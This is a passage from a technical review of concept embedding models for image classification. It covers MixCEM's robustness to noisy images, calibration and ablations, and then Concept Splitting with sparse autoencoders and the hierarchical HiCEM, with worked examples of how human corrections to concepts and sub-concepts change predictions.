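| Scalar | 56.5 → 79.6 | 5.4 → 79.6 | 76.3 → 69.6 | 15.4 → 69.6 |
| Hybrid | 72.1 → 87.5 | 4.8 → 24.3 | 89.4 → 92.4 | 18.1 → 28.6 |
| ProbCBM | 60.6 → 87.8 | 4.3 → 87.8 | 67.1 → 75.6 | 7.6 → 75.6 |
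| CEM | 74.4 → 92.1 | 6.8 → 44.6 | 90.1 → 96.7 | 17.4 → 35.5 |
| IntCEM | 72.6 → 96.1 | 8.0 → 78.0 | 88.7 → 96.8 | 20.0 → 42.1 |
| MixCEM | 74.6 → 96.6 | 11.6 → 90.4 | 88.7 → 98.5 | 16.7 → 83.7 |

MixCEM ranks first in every column. On noisy animals, it scores 48 points higher than the CEM and almost 42 higher than IntCEM. IntCEM does surprisingly well on noisy birds for a model with no mechanism for handling noise, perhaps because its training heavily penalises errors after corrections, but it doesn't do similarly well on noisy animals.

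Most of the improvement, however, comes only after many corrections. On noisy animal images, MixCEM was no more accurate than the CEM before any correction. Its accuracy was 45% with 40% of the concept groups corrected and 72% with 80% corrected. A person with time to correct only a few groups would still get the wrong class for most of these images.

With the complete concept sets, MixCEM reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy birds and 100% on noisy animals once every concept was correct. The scalar model and ProbCBM did about as well, since the true concept labels are then enough to identify the class. But MixCEM needed fewer corrections on the birds. With a fifth of the concept groups corrected, it classified 62% of the noisy birds correctly, against 57% for IntCEM, 38% for the scalar model and 33% for the CEM.

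On clean images, MixCEM's accuracy without corrections was at most about two points below that of the best concept-based model, and its concept probabilities were usually a little less reliable than the best model's. One training pass through the bird data took MixCEM 50 seconds, compared with 30 for a CEM and 54 for IntCEM. A version of MixCEM trained with IntCEM's learned policy for choosing concepts gave the best results on noisy bird images, but IntCEM with its own policy was sometimes better on clean ones with the full concept list.

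### Does MixCEM meet the minimum?

To check bounded intervenability, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated how accurate a classifier could be from the corrected labels alone. They trained a small network on true concept labels, hiding a random quarter of them each time. The estimated accuracy was 87.6% with all 22 bird concepts corrected and about 76% with all nine animal concepts corrected. MixCEM's accuracy stayed near or above the estimate, except on CIFAR-10 and for a short stretch on faces. The network was rarely trained with most of the labels hidden, so the estimate is probably too low when a person has corrected only a few concepts, which would make that part of the test too easy to pass.

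The researchers attribute the shortfalls to unreliable concept labels, which make the concepts hard to learn. On CIFAR-10, another possible cause is the small value of $\lambda_p$. Model selection gave 0.1 for that task and 1 for all the others, so training put much less weight on making the fixed vectors usable on their own. In a separate test on birds, small values of $\lambda_p$ made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy photographs.

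MixCEM exceeded the label-only estimate on some noisy images, which the researchers take as a sign that its residuals still supply useful information. This is convincing for the animals, where MixCEM reached 83.7%, but not for the faces. After corrections, ProbCBM reached 63.0% on the same noisy faces, slightly above MixCEM's 62.5%. A fully corrected ProbCBM uses only constants chosen by the labels, so the labels alone must be enough to reach at least 63%.

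That figure also changes the interpretation of the earlier face results. Six correct labels leave four possible classes of very uneven size, so a good guess among them is often right. Scalar models that stayed near 30% evidently used the labels badly, and comparing IntCEM with them overstated how much leakage it needs to reach 70% on clean faces.

### Other kinds of unfamiliar image

MixCEM also kept its lead when the researchers blurred, rotated, rescaled or shrank the test photographs. When they shrank the photographs to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM led CEM and IntCEM by up to about 20 points.

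In another test, each example was a set of 11 handwritten digits, five of which served as concepts, and the task was to predict whether the sum of all 11 exceeded a quarter of the maximum. The researchers then replaced the handwriting with photographs of house numbers. With all five concepts set to their correct values, MixCEM's ROC-AUC was about 3 points above ProbCBM's, 7 above IntCEM's and 31 above the CEM's. The gap with the CEM is weak evidence of how the models compare on unfamiliar images, because the researchers had trouble getting the CEM to work on this task at all.

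TravelingBirds, a version of CUB made by Koh and colleagues, instead puts each species in front of one type of scene in training and a different type in testing. For example, every yellow-headed blackbird might stand on an aircraft carrier in training and in a sauna in testing. With an incomplete concept set and all concepts corrected, MixCEM beat IntCEM by more than ten points on the changed backgrounds. With the full set and no corrections, the scalar, hybrid and ProbCBM models were all more accurate than MixCEM. The researchers suggest that constant representations make it harder for a model to learn from the background. This explanation fits the scalar model and ProbCBM better than the hybrid.

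### When the model is confidently wrong

The gate depends on how sure the model is, and a model can be sure and wrong. Suppose the noise leads MixCEM to give "large" a probability of 0.05 on the photograph of the raven. The factor is 0.71, so the birdwatcher's correction selects

$$(1.2, 0.4) + 0.71 \times (-0.9, 0.4) \approx (0.56,\ 0.69).$$

The score is −0.13, and the model still predicts "crow". With these numbers, the correction works only if the model's original probability was between about 0.075 and 0.925.

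Calibration might fix this. If Platt scaling halves the raw score, the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.19, the factor falls to 0.31 and the score after the correction becomes 0.4, which gives "raven". But the researchers fit the calibration on ordinary validation images, so it can remove the model's usual overconfidence but may not suit a noisy photograph.

Concepts that the model predicts correctly can cause the same problem. If the model correctly assigns a high probability to black plumage, the gate for that concept is open too, and a damaged residual reaches the label predictor. The gate stays open even after the birdwatcher confirms that the plumage is black.

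The paper's ablations, which changed one setting at a time, are partly reassuring. Calibration clearly helped on noisy images in the two incomplete tasks, as one would expect if overconfidence had been keeping gates open. Even without calibration, MixCEM reached high accuracy after corrections. Removing the random deletion of residuals made little difference on birds but made corrections noticeably less effective on noisy faces.

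More surprisingly, MixCEM still improved greatly with corrections on both clean and noisy bird images when $\lambda_c$ was set to 0, which removes the concept loss. Without that loss, little in training ties the model's probabilities to the concept labels, so their entropy should be a poor measure of its uncertainty about the concepts. The fixed vectors, and the loss term that trains them to work alone, may therefore contribute more than the gate. The ablations don't settle this, because none switches off the gate while keeping the residuals.

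TravelingBirds comes closest to testing confident mistakes, since a model should be less uncertain about a sharp photograph with a misleading background than about a noisy one. MixCEM's weaker results there before any correction suggest that its gates often stayed open. Corrections still raised its accuracy above the label-only estimate throughout, so a person could repair many of the errors even with open gates.

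Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that corrected MixCEMs don't always recover their full accuracy on unfamiliar images when concepts are missing. On the animals, accuracy was still 15 points lower for noisy photographs than for clean ones after every correction. They also note that some images are so degraded that the person can't identify the concept either. A birdwatcher who can't tell whether the bird is large can't correct that concept, and the model may continue to use a damaged residual.

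## Hierarchical concept embedding models: finding and representing sub-concepts (2026)

The vectors in a CEM contain information that nobody labelled, so a person can't check or correct it. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) propose finding some of this information in a trained CEM and turning it into further concepts.

Suppose a CEM predicts recipes from photographs of ingredients in kitchens. The annotators recorded whether each photograph contains vegetables, but not which ones. The CEM may still produce different vectors for "contains vegetables" when the photograph shows onions than when it shows carrots. The label predictor can use the difference, because chips need potatoes and a chilli needs onions. Onions and carrots also look different, and the concept loss does little to keep that difference out of the vectors. Espinosa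 Zarlenga and colleagues found a hint of this in 2022, when the vectors for "has white wings" formed small clusters inside the two large ones.

If the vectors separate onions from carrots, both can become concepts without anyone labelling either. Hill and colleagues call them sub-concepts of the parent concept "contains vegetables". A positive sub-concept, such as onions, can be present only when its parent is present, and a negative one only when its parent is absent. In one of their tasks, the digits run from 0 to 6 and the parent is "the first digit is greater than three", so the positive sub-concepts are 4, 5 and 6, and the negative ones are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

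### Splitting a concept

Concept Splitting, the method for finding sub-concepts, starts from a CEM that has finished training on the coarse labels. For each concept, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the CEM on every training image and store the concept's vector.
2. Divide the vectors into two sets, according to whether the CEM predicted that the concept is present or absent.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on each set, to find features that recur in the vectors.
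4. Apply a threshold to each feature, which gives every training image a new yes/no label.
5. Look at the images that activate a feature most strongly, and name the sub-concept after what they have in common.

The researchers then train a new model on the original labels and the new ones together.

The division in step 2 prevents a false discovery, as Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik explained in *Train it, Extend it, Retrain it*, a 2024 workshop paper. A CEM mixes a "present" and an "absent" vector, so the vectors for images with a high probability of vegetables lie far from those for images with a low probability. A method that searched all the vectors at once would probably find that gap and rediscover vegetables.

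They divide the photographs' vectors by the CEM's predictions rather than the annotators' labels, because the prediction determines which of the two vectors dominates the mixture. The CEM's mistakes therefore carry over. If it fails to detect the onions in a dark photograph, that photograph's vector joins the "absent" set and can't help define "onion". The photograph will also lack the onion label when the next model trains on it.

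### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder does so from a few active features out of a large learned dictionary. Let $e$ be a concept's vector for one image. The encoder gives each feature $k$ an activation $z_k \ge 0$, most of which are zero, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features:

$$\hat{e} = b + \sum_k z_k\, d_k.$$

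Each direction $d_k$ has as many entries as $e$, and the vector $b$ is the same for every input. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and $b$ to make the squared difference between $e$ and $\hat{e}$ small.

Suppose the vectors have two numbers, $b$ is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A photograph with the vector $(0.9, 0)$ needs only the first feature, while one with $(0.9, 0.8)$ needs both, with activations of 0.9 and 0.8. If the first feature is active on photographs of onions and the second on photographs of carrots, the autoencoder has separated the two vegetables. A threshold of 0.5 on the activations would then give the second photograph both labels.

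Hill and colleagues keep the number of active features small with BatchTopK, a variant of the simplest rule, which would keep the $k$ strongest features for each image. BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of $n$ images together, keeping the $n \cdot k$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero. With three images and $k = 2$, it keeps six activations, which might be four for a photograph of a crowded worktop and one for each of two plainer photographs.

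The settings in their experiments look strange for vectors this short. Each vector has 16 numbers, but the dictionary has 12,288 features, with an average of 32 active at a time. Both dictionary settings are the defaults in the released BatchTopK code. A suitable set of 16 directions is enough to rebuild any list of 16 numbers exactly, so allowing 32 active features does little to make the network find features that mean something on their own. Hill and colleagues list as a limitation that sparse autoencoders are not guaranteed to discover meaningful concepts.

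When the pressure is strong, it can distort the features. Suppose one feature stands for root vegetables and another for carrots. On a photograph of carrots, the network can use one fewer active feature by including the root-vegetable part in the carrot direction and leaving the general feature off. The general feature then activates for every root vegetable except carrots. Researchers call this feature absorption. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders trained on images and found that absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies among the learned features. They also found a milder form, in which a stronger carrot feature weakens the general one without turning it off.

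In Concept Splitting, absorption could damage the new labels, though not the parent's label, which comes from annotators. A label made from the root-vegetable feature would be "absent" on photographs of carrots, and the next model would learn this error. A person who then correctly confirmed root vegetables on a photograph of carrots would contradict the training labels, much like the birdwatcher whose black tern has white underparts.

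### Naming what the features found

The new labels were easy to name in a task with pairs of handwritten digits. For example, one label's meaning, "the top digit is 6", was clear from sixteen random images with that label.

For ImageNet, with its 1.2 million training photographs, Hill and colleagues automated the step with CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. They trained a linear classifier to recognise a new label from CLIP's image vectors, then ran it on CLIP's vectors for 20,000 common English words and chose the highest-scoring word. Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-Then-Name*, had worked in a similar order, first discovering a model's concepts with sparse autoencoders, then naming them and building a classifier on top.

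A discovered concept's name matters a lot for corrections, because a person answers according to the name, while the model has learned the label. The two can differ even when the name seems obvious. In the 2024 workshop paper, Hill and colleagues interpreted one discovered concept as "the second digit is one". Surprisingly few of the images with that label had 0 as their first digit, so the label apparently also carried some information about the first digit. If someone correctly confirms that the second digit is 1 when the first is 0, the model receives a value that it mostly saw with other first digits in training.

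That earlier method, Concept Excavation, used k-means clustering instead of a sparse autoencoder. It added one concept at a time and retrained the CEM from scratch after each, which took about 14 hours for ten concepts on the AwA2 animal dataset. The retrained models predicted the new concepts well, but correcting those concepts raised accuracy only slightly at most and sometimes lowered it. The group suspected that the discovered labels were less accurate than the annotators' and captured more than the concepts' names suggested.

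### Clusters for sub-concepts that exclude each other

An appendix to the 2026 paper describes a version of Concept Splitting that returns to clustering. It uses TURTLE, a method from *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić, 2024). TURTLE searches for a way to label the images so that simple classifiers can separate the groups by a wide margin. It can combine several representations of the same images, so Hill and colleagues supply vectors from two CEMs, one built on CLIP and one on DINOv2, another pretrained image model.

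They take only the images on which both CEMs agree about the parent, and cluster the "present" and "absent" images separately. To choose the number of clusters, they try a range and compute a silhouette score for each image,

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other images in its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The score approaches 1 when an image sits well inside its own cluster and is negative when it lies closer to another. They keep the number of clusters with the highest average score. Each cluster then becomes a sub-concept, and every training image outside it receives the label "absent". That includes images on which the two CEMs disagreed about the parent, even if they do show the sub-concept.

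An image belongs to exactly one cluster, so the sub-concepts on each side exclude each other. This works for digits, since a digit that is 4 can't also be 5, but it works poorly for vegetables. A photograph of onions and carrots has to go in the onion cluster, the carrot cluster or a separate cluster for the pair, and five vegetables allow 31 combinations. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem because several of its features can be active at once.

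Neither version was consistently better at recovering the sub-concepts. Hill and colleagues favour the sparse autoencoder because it doesn't require repeated clustering or merging clusters that turn out to have the same meaning.

### Building the parent from its sub-concepts

The hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM) builds a parent concept's vectors from those of its sub-concepts. An ordinary CEM trained on the new labels would treat "vegetables", "onion" and "carrot" as three separate concepts. It could predict an onion but no vegetables for the same photograph, and confirming the onion would leave "vegetables" unchanged.

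It begins like a CEM. From the latent code $h$, two generators compute a preliminary "present" vector and a preliminary "absent" vector for parent concept $i$:

$$\tilde{c}_i^+ = \phi_i^+(h), \qquad \tilde{c}_i^- = \phi_i^-(h).$$

Each positive sub-concept $j$ has a generator of its own, which takes the parent's preliminary "present" vector as input, and a shared scoring function $s$ turns the result into a probability:

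$$\hat{c}_{ij}^+ = \phi_{ij}^+(\tilde{c}_i^+), \qquad \hat{p}_{ij}^+ = s(\hat{c}_{ij}^+).$$

The parent's final "present" vector is the sum of its sub-concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its probability:

$$\hat{c}_i^+ = \sum_j \hat{p}_{ij}^+\, \hat{c}_{ij}^+.$$

The negative sub-concepts produce the final "absent" vector $\hat{c}_i^-$ in the same way, starting from $\tilde{c}_i^-$.

The model also needs a probability for the parent. It takes the highest probability among the positive sub-concepts, $\hat{p}_i^+$, and the highest among the negative ones, $\hat{p}_i^-$, and computes

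$$\hat{p}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat{p}_i^+ + 1 - \hat{p}_i^-\big).$$

A likely onion is evidence for vegetables, and a likely negative sub-concept is evidence against them. The formula gives the two equal weight.

The model finds the highest probability with a soft maximum, a smooth function that lets training adjust all the sub-concepts and not only the leading one. A common form is an average whose weights grow exponentially with the values. Hill and colleagues first rescale the probabilities to a range from −100 to 100, which brings the result very close to the true maximum. For example, probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7 become −60 and 40, so exponential weights favour the larger by a factor of $e^{100}$, and in practice only the leading sub-concept affects the result.

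This means weak evidence for several vegetables doesn't accumulate. If five vegetables each have a probability of 0.3, the maximum is still 0.3. If they occurred independently, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 0.83.

The model then mixes the two final vectors, weighted by the parent's probability, as a CEM does, and passes only the parents' embeddings to the label predictor. A correction to "onion" can therefore affect the class only through the embedding for "vegetables".

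The training loss is also the same as a CEM's, except that the concept term covers both concepts and sub-concepts. Hill and colleagues give the concept term a weight of 10, twice the weight in the 2022 bird experiments. They use RandInt with the usual probability of 0.25.

### An example with onions and carrots

Suppose "contains vegetables" has two positive sub-concepts, "onion" with the vector $(1, 0)$ and "carrot" with the vector $(0, 1)$. The model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7. There is one negative sub-concept, "only fruit", with the vector $(-1, -1)$ and a probability of 0.4. The parent's "present" vector is

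$$0.2 \times (1, 0) + 0.7 \times (0, 1) = (0.2,\ 0.7),$$

and its "absent" vector is $(-0.4, -0.4)$. The probability of vegetables is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 + 1 - 0.4) = 0.65,$$

and so the label predictor receives

$$0.65 \times (0.2, 0.7) + 0.35 \times (-0.4, -0.4) \approx (-0.01,\ 0.32).$$

The model now gives carrots a higher probability than vegetables, 0.7 against 0.65, which is impossible if every carrot is a vegetable. The parent's probability is lower than that of its likeliest positive sub-concept whenever $\hat{p}_i^+ + \hat{p}_i^- > 1$. A photograph can't show both carrots and only fruit, so a sum above 1 means that the evidence is contradictory, and the formula takes the midpoint between the two values it implies for the parent. One of Grandien and colleagues' requirements for a hierarchy is that a parent should, on average, be at least as active as its child. They allow exceptions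 on single images, but these may confuse a user who sees both probabilities on one screen.

### Correcting at two levels

A person can correct either the parent or a sub-concept. If the person corrects the parent, the model selects the parent's "present" or "absent" vector, as a CEM does. If the person says that a sub-concept is absent, the model sets that sub-concept's probability to 0. If the person says that a positive sub-concept is present, the model sets its probability to 1, sets the probabilities of the parent's other positive sub-concepts to 0, and marks the parent as present. Negative sub-concepts work the same way, except that confirming one marks the parent as absent.

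In the example, these corrections have the following effects:

| Correction | "Present" vector | Probability of vegetables | Input to the label predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.65 | (−0.01, 0.32) |
| Vegetables present | (0.2, 0.7) | 1 | (0.2, 0.7) |
| Onion absent | (0, 0.7) | 0.65 | (−0.14, 0.32) |
| Onion present | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |

Confirming the vegetables removes the "only fruit" part and keeps the model's mixture of onion and carrot. Ruling out the onion has a small effect, because the model had given it a low probability and the carrot still determines the parent's probability. If the person ruled out the carrot instead, the highest positive probability would fall to 0.2, and the probability of vegetables would fall to 0.4.

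Confirming the onion has by far the largest effect because it determines the parent concept, vegetables, and every other sub-concept. The 2024 methods for spreading corrections between concepts had to learn such links from data. In a HiCEM, the link from onion to vegetables follows from the definition of a positive sub-concept, so it can be wrong only if the discovered label is wrong.

The selected vector still comes from the image, so damage from noise or shadow should survive these corrections, as it does in a CEM.

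### When the onion removes the carrot

Now suppose the photograph shows both onions and carrots, and the model was right about the carrots but missed the onions. When a person says that onions are present, the input to the label predictor becomes $(1, 0)$. The probability of carrots drops from 0.7 to 0, even though the person said nothing about carrots.

If the task is to tell an onion soup from a carrot-and-onion soup, only the second number matters. A label predictor could have used the value of 0.32 to choose the right soup before the correction, but would choose the wrong one afterwards. The model's explanation is also worse, since it now gives a carrot probability of zero for an image that contains carrots.

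If the person then confirms the carrots too, the same rule, taken literally, sets the onion to 0 and gives $(0, 1)$. Only the vegetable confirmed last stays marked as present, so no sequence of "present" answers can mark both.

All of this follows from the rule as Hill and colleagues publish it, but they don't report measuring it. The rule is right for sub-concepts that exclude each other. If a model reads a 4 as a 5, confirming the 4 should remove the 5. But the paper's main method for finding sub-concepts allows them to overlap. The clustering method, which keeps them from overlapping, is in the appendix.

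The datasets described in the appendices include both sub-concepts that exclude each other and sub-concepts that can occur together. Digits exclude each other, as do the shapes and colours in an artificial dataset. So do macaroni and spaghetti in PseudoKitchens, the group's collection of computer-generated kitchen scenes, because each pasta recipe uses only one type. Vegetables can appear together, since the risotto and the vegetable pasta in that collection both contain an onion and a random selection from the vegetable group. Among the animals of AwA2, the parent "teeth" covers teeth for chewing and teeth for eating meat, and an omnivore can have both. A bird's dark wing can be black and brown. The appendices describe no exception to the rule for sub-concepts that can occur together.

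The harm depends on which sub-concepts are needed to identify the class. In PseudoKitchens, rice and cheese are enough to identify a risotto, so losing the carrots probably does little harm. Correcting sub-concepts did raise overall accuracy there. The loss would matter more if two classes shared one sub-concept and differed in another, as the two soups do.

A trained model may also lose less than the example suggests. The onion's vector has 16 numbers and comes from the parent's preliminary vector, which can describe everything on the worktop. Some information about carrots may therefore leak into the onion's vector and remain there after the correction. The leakage would then hide a fault in the rule, and nobody could tell from the probabilities that this was happening.

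The simplest alternative would be to leave the other sub-concepts unchanged, which gives $(1, 0.7)$ here. A model could do this for groups whose training labels overlap and keep the published rule for the others.

### A vegetable that fits none of the sub-concepts

The probabilities in the parent's vector don't have to add up to 1, and the model doesn't rescale them. If onion and carrot have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.1, the "present" vector is $(0.05, 0.1)$. When a person confirms that vegetables are present, this near-zero vector replaces the "absent" vector. The correction removes the evidence for fruit but supplies almost no evidence for vegetables. An ordinary CEM would supply a full-strength "present" vector, because it doesn't multiply that vector by other concepts' probabilities.

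This can happen when the photograph shows a courgette and nobody has a sub-concept for courgettes. Say the model takes it for an onion, with probabilities of 0.9 for onion, 0.05 for carrot and 0.1 for "only fruit". The probability of vegetables is 0.9, which is fine. A person then says, truthfully, that there is no onion. The "present" vector shrinks from $(0.9, 0.05)$ to $(0, 0.05)$. Once the model recomputes the parent, the probability of vegetables falls to

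$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.05 + 1 - 0.1) = 0.475.$$

So a true correction about onions has made the model less confident that a courgette is a vegetable. If the person now also confirms the vegetables, the label predictor receives $(0, 0.05)$.

Dividing by the sum of the probabilities wouldn't help, because it would turn $(0, 0.05)$ into $(0, 1)$, which gives carrot full weight. Training could partly compensate by making the sub-concepts' vectors longer, so that even a small probability gives a usable signal. RandInt somewhat encourages this by setting parents to "present" during training. But the signal would still consist of onion and carrot vectors.

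The formula for the parent's probability has a related weakness. If the model correctly gives every positive and negative sub-concept a probability of 0, the formula yields exactly 0.5, whatever the photograph shows. On the courgette, the parent's label pushes the parent's probability towards 1 while the labels for onion and carrot push their probabilities towards 0, and the model can't achieve both. The soft maximum doesn't allow for a parent that is present without any of its listed children. Grandien and colleagues point out that this can happen either because the right child is missing from the list or because the parent appears in a generic form.

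In practice, the list of sub-concepts is likely to have gaps. Hill and colleagues trained the HiCEM only on discovered sub-concepts that they could match to a known concept or had selected for a user study. The parent concepts' probabilities still ranked images almost as well as a CEM's did, but ranking is a lenient test here, since a courgette with a probability of 0.5 still ranks above a fruit salad with 0.1.

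The group's next model, described in *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), changes both formulas. It computes the parent's probability directly from the two preliminary vectors, and it combines the sub-concepts' vectors with a learned layer instead of the weighted sum.

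## What correcting sub-concepts achieved, and deeper hierarchies (2026)

To test whether Concept Splitting finds real sub-concepts, Hill and colleagues merged the fine labels in their datasets into coarse ones, trained a CEM on the coarse labels, and compared the discovered sub-concepts with the withheld fine labels. The fine labels also served as the simulated expert's answers in the correction tests.

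### Six tasks with coarse labels

| Task | Class | Concepts supplied | Concepts hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD | Sum of two handwritten digits, each from 0 to 6 | Whether each digit exceeds 3 | Each digit |
| SHAPES | A shape, its colour and the background colour (48 combinations) | Polygon or not; light and dark colours | The exact shape and colours |
| CUB | 200 bird species | Whether each body part is light or dark | The exact colours |
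| AwA2 | 50 animals | "Patterned", "teeth", "weapons" and "distal limb", plus 70 original concepts | 15 finer ones, such as spots, stripes and tusks |
| PseudoKitchens | 10 recipes | Fruit, vegetables and pasta, plus 17 single ingredients | The 12 ingredients in the three groups |
| ImageNet | 1,000 kinds of object | 55 broad categories, such as "plant" and "tool" | None |

The group made PseudoKitchens for this study with the 3D graphics program Blender. Each of its 12,000 images shows the ingredients for one recipe on the worktops and tables of one of five kitchens. The lighting and camera position vary at random, and the scenes include saucepans and utensils unrelated to the recipe. The software placed every object, so each one's exact location is known, and the labels don't depend on an annotator's judgement as they do in CUB. Some ingredients are hidden or out of frame, as they might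 be in a real photograph.

For ImageNet, the group took the supplied concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. Each image received the labels of all the broad categories above its class. The group had no hidden labels for this task, so it asked people to judge the sub-concepts.

Every model used the same image vectors from CLIP, and the group left CLIP itself unchanged.

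The coarse concepts often reveal little about the class. In MNIST-ADD, someone who knows only whether each digit exceeds 3 can guess the sum correctly about 27% of the time, if all the digits are equally common. A scalar model trained on these two concepts reached 23%, while a CEM reached 92%. Most of the CEM's accuracy must therefore come from leakage. Its vectors for "greater than three" must contain a lot of information about which digit it is, which makes MNIST-ADD a favourable test for Concept Splitting.

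### Which sub-concepts counted

Hill and colleagues call the hidden labels a concept bank. They decided in advance which parent each bank concept belongs to. For example, "the first digit is 6" can only match a feature discovered under "the first digit is greater than three". For each bank concept, they calculated the ROC-AUC between its true labels and the labels from each candidate feature. They gave the concept's name to the feature with the highest score, if that score was above 0.7. They dropped every unmatched feature before training the HiCEM.

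When a label is simply yes or no, its ROC-AUC is the average of two shares: the positive images that it marks and the negative images that it leaves unmarked. Suppose a feature marks half of the photographs with onions and wrongly marks 5% of the others. Its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.50 + 0.95) = 0.725,$$

so it can become the "onion" label for the next model, although it misses every second photograph with onions.

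The rule also limits which sub-concepts the averages cover. If Concept Splitting found onions and carrots but no feature matched potatoes, peppers or courgettes, the average would cover only onions and carrots and could still be high. The averages therefore measure how well the models predict the sub-concepts that passed the rule, but not how much of the hidden hierarchy Concept Splitting recovers.

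Each autoencoder has 12,288 features, so chance could have slightly improved some matches. But the group matched features on training images and measured the final scores on test images, where that improvement should disappear.

The abstract's claim that Concept Splitting needs no additional annotations is true of the discovery step, but in five of the six tasks the experiments then used the hidden labels to choose which features the HiCEM would train on. Anyone without such labels would have to choose among thousands of features by eye. This could still be much less work than labelling 10,000 photographs ingredient by ingredient, but the experiments don't show how good the resulting HiCEM would be.

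On ImageNet, the group used no bank and kept the sub-concepts selected for its user study. But all the corrections it reports there are to the 55 supplied categories. So all the evidence about correcting discovered sub-concepts comes from models whose sub-concepts were chosen with the help of hidden labels.

### How accurately the models predicted them

These are the average ROC-AUCs for the matched sub-concepts on test images, over three training runs:

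| Model | MNIST-ADD | SHAPES | CUB | AwA2 | PseudoKitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCEM without splitting | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| CEM with discovered concepts | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| HiCEM with discovered concepts | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The HiCEM without splitting is a control with the same architecture as the full HiCEM but no labels for its sub-concepts, which the group matched to the bank after training. Its high scores on digits and shapes mean that training on the class and coarse concepts is often enough to produce something close to the hidden concepts. Splitting added 0.13 on PseudoKitchens and 0.15 on AwA2, but only 0.04 on birds.

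Even this comparison probably favours splitting a little. The control has only as many sub-concepts to match as the finished HiCEM, whereas Concept Splitting can pick the best of thousands of features.

The CEM in the second row treats coarse and discovered concepts as one flat list. Its scores equal the HiCEM's, so the improvement comes from the discovered labels, and arranging them in a hierarchy doesn't help the model predict them.

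The group also tried a label-free concept bottleneck model, which normally takes its concepts from a language model and uses a vision-language model such as CLIP to link them to images. It scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the three tasks with reported results. For birds, the group matched 27 of the model's concepts to CUB labels by hand. Some of these, such as "a duck-like bird", aren't colours, so the two methods' averages cover different concepts.

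The clustering version of Concept Splitting scored 0.90 on birds and 0.86 on PseudoKitchens. Its matching rule has no 0.7 threshold and merges clusters that match the same bank concept, so small differences between its scores and the autoencoder's mean little.

### Five points lost on birds

The percentages of correct classes before any correction were as follows:

| Model | MNIST-ADD | SHAPES | CUB | AwA2 | PseudoKitchens | ImageNet |
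|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 94 | 89 | 80 | 98 | 67 | 77 |
| Scalar | 23 | 78 | 65 | 97 | 66 | 77 |
| CEM | 92 | 89 | 76 | 98 | 66 | 79 |
| CEM with discovered concepts | 93 | 87 | 79 | 98 | 66 | – |
| HiCEM without splitting | 93 | 88 | 77 | 98 | 64 | – |
| HiCEM with discovered concepts | 92 | 87 | 74 | 98 | 65 | 78 |

Hill and colleagues conclude that replacing a CEM with a HiCEM doesn't reduce accuracy, since the HiCEM is never more than two points behind. This is true when the CEM is trained only on the coarse concepts. On birds, though, a flat CEM given the same discovered concepts reached 79%, five points above the HiCEM. The standard deviation of each figure is about one point, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

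The discovered labels raised the CEM's accuracy on birds from 76% to 79% but lowered the HiCEM's from 77% to 74%. The labels evidently contain information that helps identify the species, but the HiCEM somehow fails to benefit from it.

A likely reason is that the models put the new concepts in different places. The flat CEM adds an embedding for every discovered colour and keeps the 32 original ones, so its label predictor only gains inputs. The HiCEM passes on only the 32 parents' embeddings (512 numbers in total), which it builds from the sub-concepts' vectors in proportion to their probabilities. If the discovered label for red wings misses many red-winged birds, training on that label pushes the "red" vector's share towards zero on those birds, and the wing's embedding then carries less information about its colour. In the control, no label constrains these shares, so training can set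 them to whatever best predicts the class.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the control's result. The control does three points better than the full HiCEM even though their label predictors have the same number of inputs, so a shortage of space alone couldn't explain the difference.

### Correcting what the autoencoder found

In the correction tests, the group replaced predicted sub-concepts with the true labels from the concept bank. This is closer to real use than replacing them with the discovered labels, because a person who sees an onion will label it as one whether or not the autoencoder's feature was active on similar photographs in training.

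The results are reported only as curves, without numbers. Correcting discovered sub-concepts improved the HiCEM's accuracy overall, though some corrections had no effect and a few lowered it very slightly. In the control, whose sub-concepts had no labels in training, corrections sometimes reduced accuracy.

On CUB and PseudoKitchens, corrections raised accuracy more in the HiCEM than in the flat CEM with the same concepts. The group takes this as support for the hierarchical design. On CUB, however, the HiCEM started five points less accurate, so some of its larger gain may only have closed that gap.

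A single answer also changes more in a HiCEM. If someone confirms that a wing is red, the model marks the parent concept as present and the other colours under it as absent. In the flat CEM, the same answer changes only the vector for red wings, and the person would have to correct the other concepts separately. Saving those steps is useful, but the comparison can't show whether the HiCEM makes better use of each true value or just receives more of them per answer. Giving the flat CEM the same implied values would test this.

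Corrections to the coarse concepts worked about equally well in the CEM and the HiCEM. The same was true on ImageNet, although the group trained each model only once there because of the dataset's size.

### Do the names fit?

For the ImageNet study, the group recruited 20 students, colleagues, friends and relatives, who answered up to 100 questions each. Some questions named a sub-concept and its parent and asked whether the first was an example of the second. Others showed an image that Concept Splitting had labelled with a sub-concept, such as "ships", and asked whether the sub-concept appeared in it. For comparison, the group mixed in questions with random dictionary words and random ImageNet images. It discarded each person's first five answers to each type of question as practice.

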